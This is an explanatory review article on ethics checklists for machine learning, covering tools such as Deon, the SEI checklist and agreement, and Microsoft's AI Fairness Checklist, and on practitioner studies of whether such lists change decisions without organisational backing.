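# Do ethics checklists change machine learning practice? Evidence from studies of practitioners

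## What an ethics checklist for machine learning is

An ethics checklist for machine learning is a fixed list of questions or actions on ethical matters that a team goes through while building a system. It usually covers consent, privacy, bias, misuse, and what to do when the system goes wrong. Companies, hospitals and defence research centres have published such lists since about 2018. The lists are for practitioners, meaning anyone who builds or manages machine learning systems at work, such as data scientists, engineers, designers and product managers. Industry treats these checklists as part of "responsible AI", its usual name for work on the fairness, privacy, safety and accountability of AI systems.

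Suppose a data science team at a bank is about to release a model that ranks loan applications. The project folder contains an ethics checklist, a text file named ETHICS.md with 21 questions. One of them is: "Have we tested model results for fairness with respect to different affected groups". The team hasn't. It can run the test now, which might take an afternoon and might reveal a problem that delays the release. It can also tick the box anyway, write "N/A", or leave the file unopened. Some people who study these checklists think they improve decisions, others think they do so only where the organisation backs them, and others think they turn ethics into paperwork.

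### Why checklists appeared

Ethical principles for AI came before the checklists. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) pointed to more than 70 documents from the previous three years that recommended such principles, written by companies such as Google and IBM, governments and academics. The documents mostly agreed with each other. The paper cites a review of 84 such documents in which transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development announced that 42 countries had adopted its own set of principles.

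Developers could not tell from these abstract principles what to do. Morley and colleagues describe developers' growing frustration at how little such principles helped in their daily work, and cite a 2019 survey in which 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources for ethical questions. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, later raised the same problem when it asked what a data science team would do differently if told to make its AI "fair and governable".

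An ethics checklist tries to turn principles into tasks that a team can carry out. For the bank's team, that could mean replacing "be fair" with "compare the error rates for men and women". Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil argued for checklists in a 2018 article, "Of Oaths and Checklists", and within about two years three quite different ones were in circulation.

### Deon

Deon is a small command-line program from DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions. *An ethics checklist for data scientists*, the program's documentation, credits the Loukides article as a heavy influence and recommends adding the checklist as the first step of a project. A data scientist types `deon -o ETHICS.md`, and the program writes the default checklist to a file of that name alongside the project's other files. It can also append the checklist to a Jupyter notebook, a document in which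 many analysts keep their code, results and notes together.

The current default list has 21 items in five sections: data collection, data storage, analysis, modeling and deployment. Item A.1 covers whether human subjects have actively opted in and understand the uses they are consenting to. B.3 covers a schedule for deleting data the team no longer needs. Under D.1, the team confirms that the model does not rely on unfairly discriminatory variables or on proxies for them, as a postcode can be for race. E.3 covers whether anyone can switch the model off or return to an earlier version.

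Some items conflict. A.3 is meant to reduce the personal information a team collects, but A.4 is a prompt to consider collecting race or gender so that the team can later test its results for bias. The bank's team cannot fully satisfy both, and the list has no rule for choosing between them. DrivenData accepts this, explaining in its documentation that at this level of abstraction it cannot recommend specific actions, such as removing a given variable from a model, and that it therefore framed most items as prompts to discuss or consider.

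The wording only partly supports that. All 21 items are questions that can be answered with just "yes", and only five have "considered" or "discussed" as a main verb. The rest are about whether a plan exists, whether someone ran a test, or whether the documentation is good enough. A team can use Deon to start a conversation or just to tick all 21 items.

DrivenData encourages teams to delete items, mark them "N/A" or write their own list. But anyone proposing a new item for the default list must supply a published case in which neglecting the principle led to concrete rather than hypothetical harm. DrivenData's companion page, *Data ethics in the real world*, pairs the items with such cases. The maintainers also reject items that are too vague (their example is "do no harm") or too specific ("remove social security numbers from data").

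### The SEI's checklist and agreement

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University is a research centre that the US government funds, largely for defence work. In 2019 it published *Designing Ethical AI Experiences: Checklist and Agreement*. In an ethics agreement, team members commit to stated ethical duties for the system they are going to build, whereas most of Deon's questions are about what a team has already done or arranged.

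Smith (2022), in *Engaging with Ethics to Make Trustworthy Experiences*, presents the framework that goes with the checklist. Carol Smith, a researcher at the SEI, sorts its duties under four themes:

- Accountable to humans. People keep ultimate control of the system, and a person makes the final decision wherever someone's life, quality of life, health or reputation is at stake. The team explains the system's significant decisions and makes sure that people can override, appeal and reverse them. It also spells out which responsibilities belong to the system and which to humans.
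- Cognizant of speculative risks and benefits. The team works out the full range of harmful and malicious uses along with the good ones. It settles in advance who can report abuse, to whom, and whether to turn the system off.
- Respectful and secure. The team respects privacy and data rights, and builds a system that is robust, reliable and secure in ways its users can understand.
- Honest and usable. The system identifies itself as an AI system, and the team is open about known biases and problems, to the point of overcommunicating.

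Smith works through an invented product called SmartPackage, which tracks a household's deliveries and photographs them on arrival. The duty to define responsibilities becomes a set of small questions about whether the system or the customer decides when to send an alert. The duty to respect privacy becomes the question of who can see pictures of the parcels and the address. In a later talk, *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, Smith (2022) revises the wording slightly, adding that teams should collect only the data they need and changing the aim of transparency from trust to "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches what the system can do.

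Smith recommends pairing the checklist with a set of ethical principles that the team has adopted, such as the Montréal Declaration, whose ten principles include well-being, privacy and equity. The checklist is then meant to bridge the gap between "do no harm" and reality. DrivenData excluded that phrase from its own list as too vague, so the two organisations seem to agree about the problem, but they differ over whether a team should also adopt the principle.

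### Microsoft's fairness checklist

Madaio et al. developed the *AI Fairness Checklist* with 48 practitioners, and Microsoft published it in 2020. It covers only fairness, but in much more detail. The preamble describes several kinds of fairness-related harm, meaning harm that falls unequally on groups of people. A system can deny some groups opportunities or resources, work less well for them, reinforce stereotypes about them, insult them, or represent them too much, too little or not at all.

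The items are grouped into six stages of a product's life, and each stage has suggested meetings for discussing its items.

| Stage | Suggested meetings | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Envisioning meetings, pre-mortems (sessions where people imagine how the project could fail), greenlighting meetings | Writes down the system's purpose and whom it affects, and considers whether it should exist |
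| Define | Spec, game plan and design reviews | Defines the architecture, the datasets and the fairness criteria |
| Prototype | Go/no-go discussions, code reviews | Documents the data and the system, and tests the prototype against the criteria and with users |
| Build | Go/no-go discussions, code reviews, ship reviews and ship rooms | Repeats the tests on the production version |
| Launch | Ship review before launch, code reviews | Joins public benchmarks, and sets up channels for feedback and a procedure for rollback |
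| Evolve | Regular product reviews, code reviews | Monitors the system in use and revises it |

Such meetings are pause points, when work already stops and a team can go through a checklist. Deon's file comes with no pause point, so the team has to find its own.

Item 3.3, from the Prototype stage, shows how detailed the checklist is. The team measures its prototype against the fairness criteria it wrote in the Define stage. It considers how much deviation it will accept, where the criteria conflict with one another or with performance, and how far the test conditions differ from real use. For example, if a voice assistant misunderstands speakers with one accent twice as often as everyone else, and the team's criteria rule that out, the team revises the system. If it cannot, it documents why, makes contingency plans and considers "aborting development".

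That last instruction recurs through the first four stages, and in the Evolve stage it changes to considering "rollback or shutdown". Deon's fairness item includes no next step for a team that gets a bad test result. But Microsoft's list only requires teams to "consider" stopping, so a team that thinks about it briefly and then ships has formally complied, whatever the effect on the system. Madaio et al. state in the document that working through the items will not guarantee fairness.

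### Kinds of checklist

Some items are reminders. Everyone at the bank knows that a live model needs an off switch and that old customer data needs a deletion date, but in a busy week they may forget to set up either. Other items are meant to start a discussion about questions the team has not yet answered. For example, in the Envision stage of Microsoft's list, the team considers whom the system will give power to and whom it will take power from.

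Most published checklists serve as both memory aids and prompts for discussion. DrivenData says the main benefit of a checklist is that important work isn't overlooked, but it also wants its items to provoke conversations. Madaio et al. put more weight on conversation. In a passage quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they suggest that the most beneficial result of a checklist may be discussion that would not otherwise have happened. The effects of discussion are harder to measure. An outsider can check whether a system has an off switch, but a discussion may leave no record, and any minutes would look much the same whether or not it changed anyone's mind.

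Checklists also differ in the answers they allow. *Responsible AI Guidance*, from the US industry group Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), uses detailed yes/no questions. Developers answer them in a self-review, and an independent reviewer can then work from their answers. An organisation can also attach rules to fixed answers. The 2026 version of the University of Rochester Medical Center's *Digital Ethics Preliminary Screening Checklist* allows "Yes", "No" or "Unclear". A team with more than two answers of "No" or "Unclear" in any section should pause and call the centre's ethics consultants, and a single "No" on a starred item should stop the work at once.

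Open questions do not allow for rules of that kind. A playbook from NIST, the US standards institute, includes questions about "to what extent" each component's output suits the setting where people will use it and about who is accountable for ethics across the system's life. Answering the first takes some thought, but somebody can answer the second by typing in a name without thinking about ethics at all. Open questions therefore do not guarantee reflection, and people may still reflect when they answer Deon's yes/no questions.

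Checklists also vary widely in length. Deon has 21 items, whereas *Checklist Advances the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US research organisation CNA, announced a list of 565 questions for military autonomous systems. CNA tied each question to a previously identified risk and meant both developers and commanders to answer the questions.

### What a checklist is not

Several other documents and tools are easily confused with ethics checklists. A code of ethics states what members of a profession or organisation owe to other people, without dividing the duty into steps. *Creating a Curious, Ethical, and Diverse AI Workforce* (Smith, 2020) compares its role for an AI team to that of the American Medical Association's code for physicians. An impact assessment is a written analysis of how a particular system is likely to affect people. In *Governance and accountability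 in AI*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to build one type, the data protection impact assessment, into system design. A datasheet records a dataset's contents and limits, and a model card does the same for a model. A software toolkit, such as the open-source Aequitas, calculates measures such as a model's error rates for each group.

A checklist can lead a team to use any of these. The Prototype stage of Microsoft's checklist suggests datasheets and model cards, and the fairness question in the bank's ETHICS.md is much easier to answer with a toolkit.

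### From a published checklist to less harm

Between the publication of a checklist and any benefit to the public lie five steps. At the bank they would go like this:

1. Uptake: the team adopts the checklist. Somebody runs Deon at the start of the project. That person may be a champion, a practitioner who pushes for responsible AI from conviction or by role, or a non-champion, who does neither.
2. Completion: the team fills the checklist in.
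3. Noticing: the team sees a problem. The comparison of error rates shows that the model turns down far more creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group than from others.
4. Decision: the team changes the system. It postpones Thursday's release and retrains the model.
5. Outcome: fewer people suffer harm. Applicants from that group who would have repaid their loans now get them.

Every step between adopting a checklist and improving a system can fail. DrivenData offers a badge that teams can add to a project's front page with one line of text. The badge shows at most that a team has adopted the checklist. If no action supports this public show of concern for ethics, it is ethics washing. A team can also fill in all 21 items without noticing a problem, or notice the gap in error rates when nobody present has the authority to change the release date. Acting can also make things worse. If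 the bank's team deletes ethnicity from its data, the model may still discriminate by postcode, and the team will no longer have the column it needs to check.

For this reason, evidence about one step is not evidence about the next. In a hypothetical case where 70% of the teams that reach each of the five steps get through it, about 17% of teams get through all five (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A researcher who looked only at whether teams that had adopted the checklist completed it would report 70%.

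Research on AI evaluation more broadly needs the same care. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) report early evidence that their framework for outside review of AI systems is usable in different organisations and effective at identifying problems specific to a system. The first finding bears on uptake and completion, and the second on noticing. Both are worth knowing, but a framework could do well on both without developers changing their systems.

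A team might also have fixed its model without the checklist. Suppose the bank employs a careful statistician who always compares error rates. If her team adopted Deon, completed it, noticed the gap and fixed the model, the fix would not be due to the checklist, because she would have found the gap anyway. To attribute the fix to the checklist, a researcher needs to compare the team with similar teams that did not have it, or with the same team before it did.

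## The case that checklists improve decisions

Supporters of checklists began by objecting to oaths. By 2018, worries over "fake news", targeted advertising and biased algorithms had led many people to suggest that data scientists should swear something like the Hippocratic Oath. In *Of Oaths and Checklists* (2018), an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil doubted that this would help. They argued that people take an oath once, if at all, and then have no reason to think about it again, and that a company can use an oath to look ethical while doing unethical work. They also argued that an oath's principles are too general to act on. A promise to obtain informed consent, for example, doesn't tell anyone how to obtain it from millions of internet users.

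The three authors preferred the surgeon's checklist, which they knew from Atul Gawande's book *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009). Surgical staff know not to leave a sponge inside the patient, but under stress somebody occasionally does. Staff who have to tick a box at every operation are less likely to forget. The authors wrote that checklists had eliminated such mistakes "almost completely", which is more than trials of surgical checklists have found.

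Their own list for data projects has 13 questions, and a team can answer 12 of them with "yes" or "no". One is whether the team can shut the software down if it behaves badly. Developers go through the list at the start, so that no requirement surprises them later, and again before every release. The questions are deliberately blunt, since a team either has worked out how people could abuse its product or hasn't. The list's creators criticized the UK government's Data Ethics Workbook, which requires substantive answers to 46 questions, because they thought it was an effective way to ensure that developers did no ethical thinking.

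DrivenData took up the idea with Deon, which Dorne and Bull present in *DrivenData On The Air* as a way to improve conversation about ethics within and between data teams. But Loukides, Mason and Patil thought that the profession already had plenty of conversation, and that "discussions don't get the hard work done". They would presumably judge a checklist by the tests a team ran and the off switches it built, whereas DrivenData could count a good argument in a meeting as a success even if the team didn't change the model.

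None of these authors sets out the case as a formal argument, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Much of the harm from machine learning comes from oversight and not from malice.
2. A question at the right time reveals the oversight.
3. A shared list lets a junior person speak.
4. A written answer creates a record.

### Oversight and self-deception

Loukides (2018), in *Don't let your ethical judgement go to sleep*, explains how well-meaning people do harm. He borrows Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick's idea of "ethical fading", in which other concerns crowd out the ethical side of a decision until people no longer see it. He imagines a startup with a new face recognition technology. Tagging family snapshots doesn't pay, so the founders make deals with advertisers, and soon they are selling the contact details of people at a party. Then someone offers them good money to build the technology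 into a dating app, and they end up making a tool for stalkers. Loukides blames this unintended harm on questions that nobody asked along the way, largely because nobody had asked them at the beginning.

This failure differs from forgetting a sponge. A surgeon gains nothing by leaving a sponge behind and will be grateful to the nurse who counts them, but the founders stand to lose a large cheque if they look too closely. Loukides himself says that people go ahead with dubious projects because they want to avoid a confrontation with management, find the work interesting, or have friends on the team. A reminder works well on someone who has forgotten, but it is much less clear that it works on someone who would rather not know. Loukides did not expect a reminder to work alone, and also wanted organisations to let employees question decisions and even stop production.

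To test the premise that harm happens because teams overlook problems, a researcher could take known cases of harm and find out what each team knew before release. If nobody had thought of the problem, the case supports the premise. If an engineer had raised it and a manager shipped the product anyway, a reminder would have changed nothing. DrivenData requires real cases for new checklist items, but these only have to show that neglecting a principle led to harm, not whether the team forgot the principle or chose to ignore it.

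Carol Smith of the SEI has described what sounds more like indifference than an oversight. She said in an interview for O'Neill's podcast episode *What Can Carol Smith’s Ethical AI Work at the DoD Teach Us* (2020) that businesses aren't always interested in this work, and that it would probably take lawsuits before many people understood its importance.

### Asking in time

Smith's main advice in the interview is to start early. She compares ethics to accessibility, which teams often put off and then find they can't fix. If nobody at the bank had arranged to collect data on applicants' ethnicity, a question raised in the final week about error rates would come too late. Smith accepts that the work slows a project, but says taking three weeks instead of two is a win if it protects people.

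Asking a question at the right time isn't enough if nobody on the team can see the answer. Smith gives the example of a violent partner who has moved out but may still have the password to the home's smart thermostat, which would let him make the house uncomfortable remotely. She thinks someone who has experienced something like this will imagine such abuse far more readily than someone who has never feared for their safety. Deon has an item on unintended uses, but a team without such a person could tick it in good faith and miss the problem.

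An experimenter could give similar teams the same flawed project, have half of them use a checklist, and count the flaws each team finds. The premise that checklists help teams find flaws would gain support if the checklist teams found more, especially flaws the list doesn't explicitly mention. It would be weaker if they found no more than the other teams, or found the flaws too late to fix them.

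### Speaking up and going on record

Suppose a junior analyst at the bank suspects that the loan model treats one ethnic group unfairly. Raising this unprompted may sound like an accusation. It is easier to read out the checklist's fairness item and say "we haven't done this one", because the team has already accepted the question as a normal part of the job. Smith similarly says that shared ethical principles give a team "explicit permission" to question the implications of its work. She also expects leaders to establish psychological safety, the confidence that people can raise a problem without suffering for it. If checklists help only where people already have that confidence, they will do little for the analysts who most need them.

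Researchers could sit in on meetings with and without a checklist and note who raises concerns. If junior staff and non-champions raised more concerns with the checklist, that would support the premise. The premise would be weaker if the same champions did all the talking, or if junior staff privately told the researcher about concerns they had not raised in the meeting.

A completed checklist leaves a record. Loukides, Mason and Patil admit that a team can tick a box after a poor analysis, but add that it has then "gone on record" as having done the work. DrivenData wants teams to document their discussions and decisions, and Smith says that the SEI's checklist supports inspection. A record might make someone hesitate before writing a false "yes", and after an accident it could help an investigator find out who gave that answer. But both effects depend on somebody reading the file, and a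 false "yes" has no consequences for the team if nobody opens ETHICS.md after the release. Truthfully answering "no" may be riskier, since a rejected applicant's lawyer could quote the answer in court.

An auditor could check this premise by asking every team that answered "yes" to the fairness question for its test results. The answers are useful evidence of testing if most of these teams can produce results, but not if teams that never ran a test answered "yes" just as often as teams that did.

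### Values levers

Katie Shilton, who studies ethics in technology design, has a theory of how a question can change technical work. In her 2013 talk *Finding Values Levers*, she defines values levers as practices that open new conversations about social values and encourage a team to agree on those values as design criteria. She found them by working alongside engineers on two projects. One team was building phone software that tracked people's locations and habits, and the other was designing a possible replacement for parts of the internet.

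Ordinary parts of technical work can prompt discussion of ethics. *Blended, not Bossy* (Shilton and Anderson, 2017) describes statisticians on the phone project who got developers thinking about how to represent data and what it meant. On a later project, a home blood test for stress and vitamin deficiency, researchers interested in ethics joined the regular meetings. When the engineers reported progress, these researchers could ask how the device would display a vitamin level, because the scale changes how abnormal the same result looks.

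A checklist meant to start conversations could do something similar, because many of its items are also technical tasks. To compare error rates, the bank's team has to discuss fairness, because it must decide which groups to compare and how large a gap it will tolerate. Shilton's definition of a lever also sets a useful standard for that discussion, because it includes agreement on a design criterion. If the team discusses fairness but doesn't write a limit on the gap into its requirements, the item has met only half of the definition.

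The phone project also shows how consulting users can mislead a team. The team held focus groups about an app that would record cyclists' routes, including the way to their homes and workplaces. Very few cyclists mentioned privacy, and some developers concluded that users didn't care about it. But the prototypes showed only the app's interface, so the cyclists had no way to see that someone could share, steal or sell the stored data. The team could still have truthfully ticked Deon's item on whether a team has consulted relevant stakeholders.

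Shilton and Anderson's evidence concerns people, often themselves, who attended meetings for years and could notice when two aims conflicted, such as openness and privacy. They call this role expensive and privileged. They did not test checklists. A checklist in a text file is much cheaper, but a person in the meeting can ask follow-up questions.

### What a signature adds

The SEI adds an ethics agreement to its checklist. In theory, people who sign it will feel bound by their promise, and their signatures make clear who is responsible. Research on whether signing changes conduct has had a troubled history.

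The best-known finding came from a 2012 paper, which reported that people cheat less if they sign an honesty statement at the top of a form, before they fill it in, than if they sign at the bottom. The idea was that signing first brings ethics to mind before people have a chance to cheat. *When We're Wrong, It's Our Responsibility as Scientists to Say So*, the researchers' later account in Scientific American, reports that people who signed at the top in the original laboratory study were 53% less likely to cheat. Governments around the world tried to use the finding.

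The 2012 finding that signing at the beginning of a form reduces dishonesty did not hold up. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 people that found no effect, including a direct repeat of the first experiment with 1,235 people instead of 101. The team included all five researchers behind the 2012 paper, and it also reexamined their field experiment with 13,488 car insurance customers. Before the experiment began, the average car in one group had driven about 15,000 miles more than the average car in the other, which random assignment should have prevented. In August 2021 the investigators behind the blog Data Colada alleged that data in the 2012 paper were fraudulent, and the journal retracted it the next month, as The Harvard Crimson reported. A famous 2002 study of another way to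 commit oneself in advance, setting deadlines against procrastination, has also been retracted. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* describes signs of data tampering.

These failures are weaker evidence about ethics agreements than they might seem. Kristal and colleagues compared signing first with signing last, and they explicitly make no claim about oaths or honour codes. They knew of two comparisons in which signing at the bottom did no better than not signing at all, but considered this too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

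*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty*, published in 2025, provides much better evidence. It reports an experiment in which 21,506 people in the UK and US played an online tax game for real money, after taking either one of 21 oaths or none. Ten of the oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect. Experts failed to predict which oaths would work best, so we can't tell whether the SEI's wording works just by reading it.

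This makes the 2018 dismissal of oaths look too sweeping. An experiment that year found that the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional society for computing, made no difference to developers' decisions. But some oaths change behaviour when people take them shortly before facing a temptation, and Loukides, Mason and Patil wanted people to use checklists in the same way.

The tax game differs greatly from an ethics agreement. A player knows the truth and only has to report it, while an engineer who signs the SEI's document takes on months of work that partly depends on other people. And if most harm comes from oversight, a promise to be good won't help the team notice what it has overlooked. A signature seems more likely to help when engineers fill in the checklist. An engineer who hasn't run the fairness test but is tempted to tick the box is in much the same position as the taxpayer in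 the game, and a well-chosen promise might make an honest answer somewhat more likely.

### A crude start

Loukides, Mason and Patil largely agree with the objection that ethics takes judgement and that 13 boxes are too crude for it. They write that their list has problems, "but it's a start", and invite teams to modify it. DrivenData calls Deon a "jumping-off point" and says it should lead to deeper discussions, not replace them. *Ethics and Data Science*, a longer 2018 report by Loukides, Mason and Patil, combines a checklist with five guidelines for data products (consent, clarity, consistency, control and consequences) and advice on building ethics into an organisation.

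This is a fair answer to the complaint that a list leaves things out, since a complete list would be longer than the workbook they mocked. It also fits a modest use for checklists that came up in Smith's interview. O'Neill asked whether a team could first check for a possible ethical problem and carry on if it found none. Smith thought that reasonable, as long as the team had seriously considered the worst cases. A tool for internal paperwork might need little more than that, but a mortgage model would need much more because the historical data are already known to carry bias.

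But the answer means a checklist's value depends on what a team does next. The team with the paperwork tool probably loses little if it stops after the list. If the bank's team does so, it has a completed file and an unchanged loan model. It may be worse off than with no checklist, since the file can reassure managers who might otherwise have asked about error rates. Loukides, Mason and Patil saw this danger in oaths, which they thought could convince people that they were "one of the good guys", and a completed checklist could do the same.

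Their instruction to tick every box before a project reaches the public may even encourage that. The University of Rochester Medical Center's rule works better here, because an honest "no" prompts a call to its ethics consultants.

Most checklists leave the team to find the next step, which it may not have the power to take. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, argues that tools for bringing values into design are useful but usually ignore the organisations and politics that limit what tech workers can do.

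## The case that checklists work only with organisational backing

Wong's complaint about tools that ignore the organisation leads to a different account of checklists, in which their usefulness depends on the support the organisation provides. On this account, the bank's analyst needs more than a reminder to compare error rates. She mainly needs a few days to do the comparison, a manager who won't hold the delay against her, and someone with the power to move Thursday's release if the result is bad. The checklist may be useful if the bank provides all this, but otherwise she only learns about a test she has no time to run.

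Much of the evidence comes from people who helped design Microsoft's fairness checklist. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to learn how these companies dealt with unfair systems and what would make a checklist succeed or fail there.

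### Designing a list with its users

The researchers had noticed that practitioners had helped design few of the published ethics checklists, and other industries had suffered from the same omission. After several airline crashes in the 1980s in which crews had misused their checklists, investigators found that aircraft manufacturers often wrote the lists and that airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped or combined items they thought redundant, and so missed critical actions. The investigators concluded that the list was only the "outer shell" of the problem, and that whether crews used it properly depended on the airline's procedures and culture.

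The 48 practitioners worked on 37 products, services and consulting projects in fields such as healthcare, finance and advertising. Fifteen were product or program managers and 13 were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so people who already cared about fairness were probably overrepresented.

The researchers began with 14 interviews, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. They showed interviewees a surgical checklist as an example, but not an AI checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and others at their institution drafted a fairness checklist from existing lists and earlier research. The draft had 6 to 14 items for each stage of a product's life.

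Nineteen people then discussed the draft in eight workshops. They stuck notes beside items they wanted to change, add or remove, and used coloured dots to mark the items their own teams would find especially easy or difficult. The researchers revised the list and turned the participants' comments into storyboards of how a checklist might fare in a company. In one, a product manager adapts a general checklist to her team's circumstances, shares it and makes sure people use it. A second round of 19 workshops, with 21 people, repeated the exercise on the revised list. Participants also reacted to the storyboards and drew their own, and the researchers then revised the list again. Two of the 38 participants must have attended both rounds.

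No team used the checklist on a real product. The researchers recorded what practitioners expected of a checklist but did not measure its effects, and they named pilot studies as their next step. Participants spoke about their current work from first-hand experience, but their statements about checklists were predictions.

### The price of speaking up

Fairness work in these companies was ad hoc. One participant's team had no process or tools for it, but sometimes an engineer would spot something that looked unfair, and colleagues would discuss it and find a fix for that case. Others said people dealt with such problems because they happened to sit near each other or met in the hallway.

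This left the work to individuals, who suffered socially for doing it. "I get paid to go fast", said one participant, whose competitors put out new versions every week. Another said that because there was no set checkpoint for raising concerns, the only way to raise one was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". A third had watched senior staff tell a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, and said this was easy for a senior person to say.

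Participants hoped that a formal list would relieve some of this burden. Several compared it to the "big red button" in software security, which lets someone stop a release without becoming known as a troublemaker. Loukides, Mason and Patil had wanted a checklist to remind people of ethical concerns, but these practitioners often remembered the concerns already and wanted a list that would make it less risky to raise them.

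Practitioners also wanted the checklist to make ethics work official. One product manager said that when a team has too much to do, it first drops whatever isn't part of an official process, even if everyone really cares. If that is right, hiring more conscientious people would help less than one might expect, because they would face the same deadlines.

### What practitioners asked for

Participants felt strongly that a checklist had to fit the way their teams already worked. Most could name moments at each stage when work already paused, though these differed from team to team, and the researchers used them to suggest pause points in the final version. Participants also wanted a team lead, usually the product manager, to be able to adapt the items. Those from startups had no formal process for any part of software development, so they had no process to fit a checklist into. Consultants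 wondered how they could monitor a system after handing it over to a client.

Getting the views of the people a system affects and checking its fairness after release looked particularly hard. Participants' teams typically tracked a live product's revenue, speed and number of users, but not its fairness, even when they had tested for fairness before launch. The researchers kept both tasks in the checklist, but a checklist doesn't provide the staff to monitor fairness after launch.

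On this view, fairness work needs support from managers. One product manager said that it would not change any of the main metrics by which the company had judged teams for years, so the time was hard to justify. Another imagined asking a vice-president to review a quarterly table that rated every product manager green, yellow or red on fairness. The vice-president could then ask why someone was rated red and help them set priorities.

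But the product manager who worried about the main numbers also worried that teams would game the checklist, saying they could easily meet a required number of criteria without making the product fairer. Another participant was suspicious of checklists altogether because highly procedural processes produce "procedural understandings of fairness", and added that companies reward product managers for looking as if they have done the right thing.

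These worries are hard to reconcile with the request that managers track fairness. A vice-president can track only what somebody has rated, and teams can game ratings. The researchers reduced this risk by leaving numerical thresholds out of the checklist and using verbs such as "scrutinize". But this makes the quarterly table harder to fill in, because a vice-president can't easily tell whether a team scrutinised its dataset for a week or for ten minutes.

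### Volunteers, launch dates and vetoes

Other interview studies from the same period help explain why individuals did so much of the work. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who did some responsible AI work, across 19 organisations, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. Some volunteers didn't know how to present this work in their performance reviews. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release.

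Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some practitioners learned to use this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Practitioners' influence within their organisations depended heavily on rank. One data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems, but more senior people made the decisions and weren't open to scrutiny.

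The researchers then held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups discussed an imaginary company with these habits. Several groups concluded that a company should first ask whether an AI system is appropriate at all, and must stop work if it isn't. They recommended a veto that no other consideration could override, available at many levels, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to internal committees, investors and board members. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their enthusiasm for vetoes is unsurprising. Still, a veto would give people the right to insist that work stop, which Microsoft's checklist doesn't do.

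For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly and said they wanted to help, but they put the launch date first, and product managers controlled the time and money that a fairness test would need. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on; one intern had three bosses in three months.

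Ali and colleagues argue that companies shift the risk of ethics work onto individuals. Promotions depended on launches and metrics, so arguing for a delay could damage a career. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected that he would have to report a serious problem just before or after a launch, and saw no protection for himself if he did. Interviewees thought that people from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure, and some felt especially bound to speak up because they had experienced discrimination.

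Their views on checklists were mixed. They didn't expect a checklist to correct a product by itself, but thought it could bring in expert reviewers, who would talk to the team in more depth. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment classed a product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve it. Most of those who had seen this arrangement liked it. As with the University of Rochester Medical Center's rule for "No" answers, somebody outside the team had to act on a written answer.

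Both studies rely mainly on champions, who might blame their employers for failures that had other causes. But Ali and colleagues also interviewed one director who had no ethics role. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the champions' isolation was real.

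### Whether the conditions persist

Companies have since made responsible AI work more formal. But in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) report that more than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed still describe it as a low priority compared with other AI development.

One technology company gave its staff much of what the practitioners of 2020 had asked for: a governance team, templates, training and step-by-step instructions. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) sat in on meetings there between April and November 2023 and found that data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One filled in the part of a design template about data sources, which helped with her immediate task, but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates afterwards, only to show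 clients that it had complied. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing.

One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the company made them compulsory. This looks like good evidence that offering support for a tool achieves little without the power to require its use. The governance team could offer help, but the data scientists could decline it, and client deadlines mattered more.

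Nahar and colleagues instead think the main obstacle was motivation, since many data scientists believed that responsible AI had nothing to do with their models. When they had to take part in an activity, they ticked the boxes with little thought. On this reading, an order from management would have got the templates filled in without helping anyone notice a problem. The study covers one company, and the researchers relied on notes because they could not record the meetings, so it can't establish how common either problem is.

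More recent surveys and interviews support the same conclusion, with some complications. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners, not all of whom worked on AI, in August 2024 and January 2025. They found that practitioners often lacked the support they needed to deal with ethical problems. Women, disabled people and people of colour reported ethical concerns more often, but also reported having more power to address them, which seems at odds with the earlier interviews about marginalised workers. Both findings can be true, since someone may be able to intervene and still face repercussions later. But the survey is a reason not to assume that the people who worry most are always the least able to act.

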